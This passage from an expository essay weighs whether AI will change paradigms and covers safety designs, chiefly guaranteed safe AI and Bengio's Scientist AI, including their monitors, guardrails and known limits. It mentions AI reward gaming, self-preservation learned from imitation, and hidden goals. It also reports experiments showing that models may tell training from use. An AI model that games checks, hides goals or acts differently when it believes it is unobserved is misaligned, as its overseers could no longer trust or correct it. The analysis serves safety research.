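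Byrnes argues that such an algorithm could exist even though nobody has found it, because simple ideas can take a long time to find. He mentions wheels on suitcases and the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was then still unsolved despite a $1 million prize. A proof found with AI appeared in November 2026. That supports Byrnes's point that a hard problem can be solvable, but it also suggests that AI might find the next paradigm.

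A commenter on the essay accepts that intelligence may have a simple core but doesn't think this makes it quick to build. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet those models took many years of research to develop. So the cortex is good evidence that a better algorithm is possible, but weak evidence about when anyone will find it.

In an early 2026 interview with Shapira, *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, Byrnes no longer predicted that language models would "plateau", since even chess engines keep improving at chess. Byrnes was somewhat surprised by how much the models could do, but still expected them to struggle more the further a task was from their training data. The mathematical results of late 2026 are evidence against this expectation, because nobody had written down those proofs before. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a computer can't check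 a business plan the way it can check a proof.

### Other sceptics and their companies

According to Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that the first AGIs may use deep learning but won't be language models. Gary Marcus expects them to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. Sutton, writing with Silver in 2025, wanted systems to learn mainly from their own experience, which would change the training more than the network. All three want a change, but none expects researchers to abandon what deep learning has achieved.

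Some researchers have founded companies on such ideas. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build world models, which predict how a situation will develop rather than the next word, and Silver left DeepMind to work on learning from experience. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all were built on language models. That fits DeepMind's sixth claim, but also Byrnes's view that the next paradigm will seem irrelevant until shortly before it takes over.

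### Estimating from how long an approach has lasted

Alexander makes a rough forecast from age alone. Suppose we look at an approach at a random moment in its life, when it has lasted *a* years. It will last at least *t* more years only if the time so far is no more than *a*/(*a* + *t*) of its whole life. Since every point in its life is equally likely, the chance of that is also *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance of a successor within *t* years is therefore

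1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*) = *t*/(*a* + *t*)

This equals 25% when *t* = *a*/3 and 50% when *t* = *a*. Alexander applies the rule to transformers and deep learning, and the table also includes two other approaches from the same history.

| Approach | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of a successor within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformers (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
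| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | about 5 years | 16 years |
| Neural networks (1950s) | about 70 years | about 23 years | about 70 years |

Alexander concludes that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should still take the next few years seriously. That seems right, but the rule is weak evidence for any particular date. It assumes that we are looking at a random moment, whereas people are asking now because AI is advancing unusually fast. Its estimates also depend on what we count as an approach and when we say it began. In 2018, when transformers were a year old, the rule would have given them a 1 in 9 chance of lasting until 2026. They did last, but one case can't refute a probability, and we picked transformers only because they survived.

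The rule also leaves out everything we know about the research itself. Alexander thinks the growing number of AI researchers and help from AI will bring the next advance sooner than the rule predicts. A successor as important as the transformer might still not be the one required for AGI.

Alexander argues more convincingly that companies won't risk a new paradigm while language models still improve with scale. If the models stopped improving, companies would spend a few months trying the ideas they already had, then continue from there. So a change in how AI is built becomes more likely if pretraining stops producing better models.

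### Pretraining sped up in 2026

Progress in pretraining hasn't stalled. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

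METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate.

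The jump looks large partly because so little happened before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, but doubts that it is. Broader indexes of ability show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output.

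Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data to confirm that pretraining still works. This supports DeepMind's third and fifth claims, at least for now. But Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open models with the same pretraining loss and found that newer ones still performed better. With loss held equal, models improved over time about half as fast as the best open models overall. A large part of recent progress therefore seems to come from other stages, such as reward training, where Byrnes expects trouble for alignment.

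### Did AI cause the acceleration?

If AI systems caused the acceleration by doing research, they might soon find a new paradigm too. But there could be more ordinary explanations. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. OpenAI's president described the model released around the start of the acceleration as the result of two years' research, which fits this timing.

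Estimates of how much AI helps its developers support the same conclusion. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast later. A 1.6-fold speedup in engineering can't by itself explain a sevenfold change, though the tools have improved since that estimate. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that progress on a broad index of ability sped up once for each company's models, in 2024 for OpenAI and in late 2025 for Anthropic. Large-scale RL could have caused both speedups, and Anthropic may simply have adopted it later.

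So the 2026 record is better evidence that the current paradigm can still improve than that AI will soon replace it. That could change quickly. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" like the one in mathematics is conceivable as soon as 2027, this time of fundamental advances in pretraining. AI systems that do research would also weaken DeepMind's fourth claim, because they could learn the skills for a new paradigm much faster than a company could retrain its staff.

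The designs that AI research agents find will depend on the goal they are given. Agents told to lower pretraining loss will probably find better ways to predict text, perhaps with a new architecture. The resulting model would still have a prior learned from human data, but it might reason in vectors that nobody can read. An agent told to find whatever earns the most reward in long projects would have less reason to keep either the human-data prior or readable reasoning.

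Regulation meant to slow AI down could also speed up a change of paradigm. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits to pretraining loss and not to pass each one until they can monitor their models well enough. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and warned that loss doesn't measure RL at all. According to Lorica, Anthropic is concerned that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of RL and give them time to find better training methods.

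### How much warning would there be?

Byrnes thinks that once the new paradigm does anything impressive, superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. A team of 15 people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. If 1,000 AI agents could each do as much as one person and divide the work perfectly, they would need about 11 days, so the length of the training runs would limit how fast the research could go.

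Byrnes expects those runs to be short as well, because training would need about a thousandth of the computing power that GPT-4 did. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new system would take 2 × 10²². Ten H100 chips, at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, could do that in

2 × 10²² ÷ (10 × 10¹⁵) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days.

Nobody outside the team would notice it using ten chips. Limits on pretraining loss wouldn't help either, since a system that never learned to predict text would have no such loss.

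The commenter on Byrnes's essay expects more warning, because weak versions of an invention usually come before strong ones. Early versions would waste computing power, so they would first become useful on huge clusters, probably in combination with language models. On this view, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody would have used a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. The history of Go programs gives some support to this view, since they took many years to get from amateur to champion level. The commenter estimates that going from a skilled player to far beyond the best human took 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

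Past discoveries in deep learning also suggest that small experiments can miss important improvements. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In an invented example, a new design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient, but makes a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. If the next paradigm is like this, a small team is unlikely to find it without others noticing, because it would look unimpressive until someone tried it on a large cluster. Patel and Han (2026) found in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that better data improved efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs improved it only 3.7-fold. However, they tested only small runs, which may understate what the designs contributed.

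A large cluster makes a new paradigm easier to notice but leaves less time to react to it. Five years passed between the first transformer and ChatGPT, and companies spent most of that time scaling up. Alexander points out that they now have the chips, so they could train a new kind of system at full size almost as soon as they committed to it.

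## Could developers choose a kind of AI because it is easier to align?

Deep learning already has more money and expertise behind it than other approaches, so a company would need a strong reason to build AI any other way. Safety could be one, and researchers have proposed two designs mainly for that reason. Guaranteed safe AI lets a system act only if a computer can prove that the system meets a safety condition. Scientist AI would predict what happens in the world without having goals of its own.

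### Guaranteed safe AI

About a quarter of the bridges that American engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use this comparison to argue that AI developers should offer a quantified guarantee with stated assumptions, and not just a record of tests passed. Their design has three parts:

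- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose a neural network controls the inlet valve of a tank whose pressure must never exceed 10 bar. Once a minute, the network reads a pressure gauge and opens or closes the valve. The world model contains three statements: the pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar a minute when the valve is open, it doesn't rise when the valve is closed, and the gauge is wrong by at most 0.1 bar.

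The engineers can't prove much about the network from its weights, so they add a rule that the valve opens only if the gauge reads 9.4 bar or less. The proof is then short and doesn't depend on how the network was built. If the gauge reads 9.4 or less, the true pressure is at most 9.5, and a minute later it is at most 10. If the gauge reads more, the valve stays closed and the pressure can't rise. So a tank that starts any minute at or below 10 bar also ends it there, and the same holds for every later minute.

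Suppose somebody fits a stronger pump, which raises the pressure by 1 bar a minute. If the gauge reads 9.4 bar when the true pressure is 9.5, the true pressure will be 10.5 bar a minute later. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to a tank with the old pump.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the world model while the system runs, with a simple backup controller ready to take over. The gauge reading could rise by at most 0.7 bar in a minute with the old pump, including errors, but it rises by at least 0.8 with the new one. If the tank is at 6 bar when this first happens, the monitor detects the change and the backup closes the valve in time. If the gauge already reads 9.4, the tank may pass the limit before the next reading.

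The guarantee can also include doubt about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality for *n* steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one step a minute and an ε of one in a million, this gives a guarantee of 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year. A guarantee of 99.9% for a year needs an ε of about two in a billion. Engineers would have to watch the tank for thousands of years to establish that by observation alone, so they would need to rely on what they know about pumps and valves.

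### Objections to formal guarantees

Most of the world is far more complicated than a tank, and so harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that a world model can include estimates of its own uncertainty, and that every other safety method also relies on assumptions about the world, though these aren't always written down. They also argue that an AI could take over only if its plans worked reliably, so a world in which such an AI is dangerous must be predictable enough to model.

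This last reply is the weakest. An attacker only has to predict the route it will take, while the verifier has to cover every route. The attacker's own model of the world could also be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

People are especially hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and proving that the system is safe in every case. For the tank, the engineers could assume that the operator might press any button at any time. But if the refund program's world model includes the possibility that a customer spends the money on something dangerous, no refund can be proved safe.

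The specification can be just as difficult, because harm is much harder to define than pressure. One proposed application is a machine that makes DNA but refuses dangerous sequences. Its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease, a relationship biologists only partly understand. Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough, because a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

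Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical hardware, which the proofs didn't cover. One proposal is to build larger systems from sensors and chips that are themselves formally verified. A partial success, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, would still be valuable.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, began a programme on these ideas in 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives its budget as £59 million. The original plan was to build mathematical tools, train specialised AI to use them, and demonstrate the results in areas such as energy and supply chains.

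In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the main competition for the AI training work shortly before applications closed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) includes an interview with Dalrymple, then the programme's director, who had come to expect ordinary frontier models to have most of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA later dropped the planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It had thought developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but they did.

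Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who is now an adviser. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that £18 million moved from AI training to the tools. The original programme was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely.

ARIA is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. According to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, teams work in eight-week sprints so that ARIA can keep adjusting its ambitions. There is a good precedent in an earlier American military programme, where formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with a crew. But the work needed to verify software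 had always grown quickly with its size, and the new projects will test whether AI can change that.

This is a sensible use of the money, but it is a different goal from alignment. Verified software would help protect a power station from an AI attacker and could help confine an AI agent, but it would not make either AI aligned. The programme also depends partly on the alignment of ordinary models. Ammann lists it as an open question whether alignment methods will keep working through large advances or changes of paradigm.

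### What cheaper proofs leave unsolved

AI systems can write ordinary proofs, and they can also help where such a proof is infeasible, as it may be for a neural network that controls a power grid. Researchers can train a second network to find a certificate, such as a function that measures how close the grid is to instability. If a checker confirms that the controller always keeps this function within a safe range, nobody has to trust the second network.

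Dalrymple adds that proof checkers are better than tests for training AI, because a proof has to cover all cases and is much harder to game. That is true if the specification is complete, but GenProg's trick of returning an empty list would also have passed a proof checker if the specification had required only sorted output.

As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend more and more on the specification and the assumptions. People therefore need to understand those parts especially well. AI can help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict, but people still have to decide which one they meant. The people affected may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A company that receives someone else's proof also needs evidence that the proof applies to the system actually in use.

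### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to avoid giving AI any goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that both main ways of training current AI are dangerous. Training by reward can produce goals that nobody intended, and imitation can copy human goals, including self-preservation. The paper proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, in which a world model generates theories to explain data and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

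Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how training would work.

1. Software rewrites the data to separate facts from claims. "The lamp arrived broken" becomes "a customer wrote on 3 March that the lamp arrived broken". Only things like measurements, calculations and proofs count directly as facts.
2. The system proposes explanations for each claim. One is always that the claim is true, and others may involve the writer's motives.
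3. Training moves a neural network's probabilities towards the Bayesian posterior, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe given the data and some starting assumptions.
4. Developers never reward the network, or choose between versions of it, according to what its answers cause in the world. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance.

Suppose 2% of lamps arrive broken, 80% of customers with a broken lamp complain, and 0.2% of customers with an intact lamp falsely claim it is broken. Out of 100,000 lamps, that gives 1,600 true claims and 196 false ones, so a claim has a 1,600/1,796, or about 89%, chance of being true. If the customer's photo has appeared in an earlier claim, and such reused photos are 50 times as common among false claims as among true ones, the probability drops to about 14%. Scientist AI would estimate whether this lamp was broken, whereas an ordinary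 language model learns what people tend to write about broken lamps.

The starting assumptions favour short theories, which should also make hidden goals less likely. If describing a hidden goal adds 10 bits to a theory, that theory starts out 1,024 (2¹⁰) times less probable. It would also have to predict the data as well as the simpler theory does.

Scientist AI could also check the actions of an ordinary agent. Suppose the refund agent is instructed to treat customers fairly, and after several frauds it proposes freezing every account in one postcode. Scientist AI would consider the plausible meanings of "fairly" and estimate the probability that the freeze violates at least one of them. If that probability is above a set limit, the software blocks the freeze. The 2026 version compares the odds of harm from the action with the odds if the system does nothing. If the freeze raises the probability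 of harm from 1% to 3%, the odds roughly triple, so the software would block it if the limit were a doubling.

Bengio's team planned to build early versions of this guardrail by fine-tuning existing language models. In the long run they want to train the system from scratch, because a fine-tuned model could keep the human habits it learned by imitation.

### How strong is the safety argument?

The central result of the 2026 paper is a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

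P(dangerous) ≤ *C* · *R*

Among all possible predictors with about the same loss, *R* is the largest share that would be dangerous before training favours any, and *C* is the most that training could multiply this share. If a harmful plan requires the predictor to classify 12 dangerous actions as safe, and each such mistake has an independent chance of 1 in 10, then *R* is about 10⁻¹². If *C* is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

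However, a neural network's mistakes are seldom independent. A network that underestimates one kind of risk may get all 12 answers wrong for the same reason, which would make *R* or *C* much larger. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small because harm on this scale needs coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards them. They haven't measured either number in a trained system.

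Even if both numbers are small, the argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. Anyone could build such an agent by repeatedly asking the predictor which action is most likely to achieve a goal, taking that action and reporting the result back. The paper also sets requirements for the software that separates facts from claims but doesn't supply a finished method. In addition, the network could hold beliefs that it can't express in words.

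A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, but a prediction that the bank will survive might also come true. Bengio and colleagues would have ordinary code choose between such forecasts, using criteria that someone still has to write, so that the predictor cannot favour one outcome.

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports a further CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing power to train and evaluate Scientist AI's main components.

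As of late November 2026, LawZero had presented mostly design and theory, with no results from a trained Scientist AI. It had also presented experiments in which existing language models could often detect when researchers had disturbed their activations. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to tell whether it is being trained or used. LawZero's work is also moving closer to agents, and its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions of the predictor as a current research direction.

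### Could a safer route win?

MIRI tried to find a kind of AI that would be easier to align, because it thought nobody could align deep learning in time. MIRI says it expected the search to fail but thought the possible benefit justified trying. A critic objected that MIRI had simply bet against deep learning and lost. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had indeed expected methods other than deep learning to reach milestones such as mastering Go. But the search's failure doesn't show that deep learning is safe, and MIRI remained as pessimistic about it as before.

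Companies have published little work as part of the same search. In the review by Delaney and colleagues, only 2 of the 80 papers were about safety by design, although the count omits unpublished research. Delaney and colleagues also considered whether reputation, regulation or better products might give companies more reason to do such work, and didn't expect much change. They suggested that governments, philanthropists and academics might have to pay for it instead, as has since happened with ARIA's programme and LawZero. Companies had more reason to adopt preference training, because the method, which researchers first developed for safety, also made chatbots more helpful.

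A safer design usually performs worse. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 1 in 100 harmless actions, an agent has only a 13% chance of completing a 200-action job without being stopped. The readable sparse networks that OpenAI trained needed at least 100 times the computing power of ordinary ones. LawZero argues that Scientist AI has no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of its predictions, but they can't replace an agent for a company that wants its software rewritten.

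Dalrymple and colleagues expect the extra cost of guaranteed safe AI to fall over time, because developers can reuse a specification and its tools, whereas they have to repeat tests for every new system. This is convincing for 10,000 identical tanks, but less so for a general assistant whose users keep finding new uses for it.

Competition makes even a small disadvantage hard to accept. A company that adopts a slower design alone loses customers to rivals whose systems remain as dangerous as before. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, and argue that competition between companies and between countries also favours more autonomous systems. They see global coordination as the only solution, and hope that countries will find it easier to agree if a safer design offers most of the benefits. Proofs could help, since rivals can check them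 without trusting each other. But Ammann's lower expectations for a gatekeeper agreement suggest that companies can't count on such an agreement soon.

Either design can be useful without replacing deep learning. A verifier or a predictor can check a language model's actions, and a company that adds one keeps its product, chips and staff. Companies seem much more likely to do this than to switch paradigms for safety's sake. However, checking each action protects people only from harms that the verifier or predictor can detect.

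Developers may also have already chosen a comparatively safe kind of AI by accident. Byrnes considers language models more trustworthy than brain-like AGI because most of their competent behaviour comes from imitating people. On this view, persuading companies to abandon language models could do harm if those companies turned to systems that learn from reward alone. Uploading a person's mind would preserve more of the person than text does, but would probably come too late.

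Bengio and colleagues don't find imitation reassuring, because a language model can imitate many kinds of people and its developers can't foresee which kind every prompt will bring out. Thousands of copies that share information quickly could also be dangerous even if they had only ordinary human faults. These risks are a good reason to prefer a working Scientist AI to a language model, but nobody has that choice yet. Among the systems companies can build now, language models still have the advantage of a prior learned from human data, at least until more reward training weakens it.
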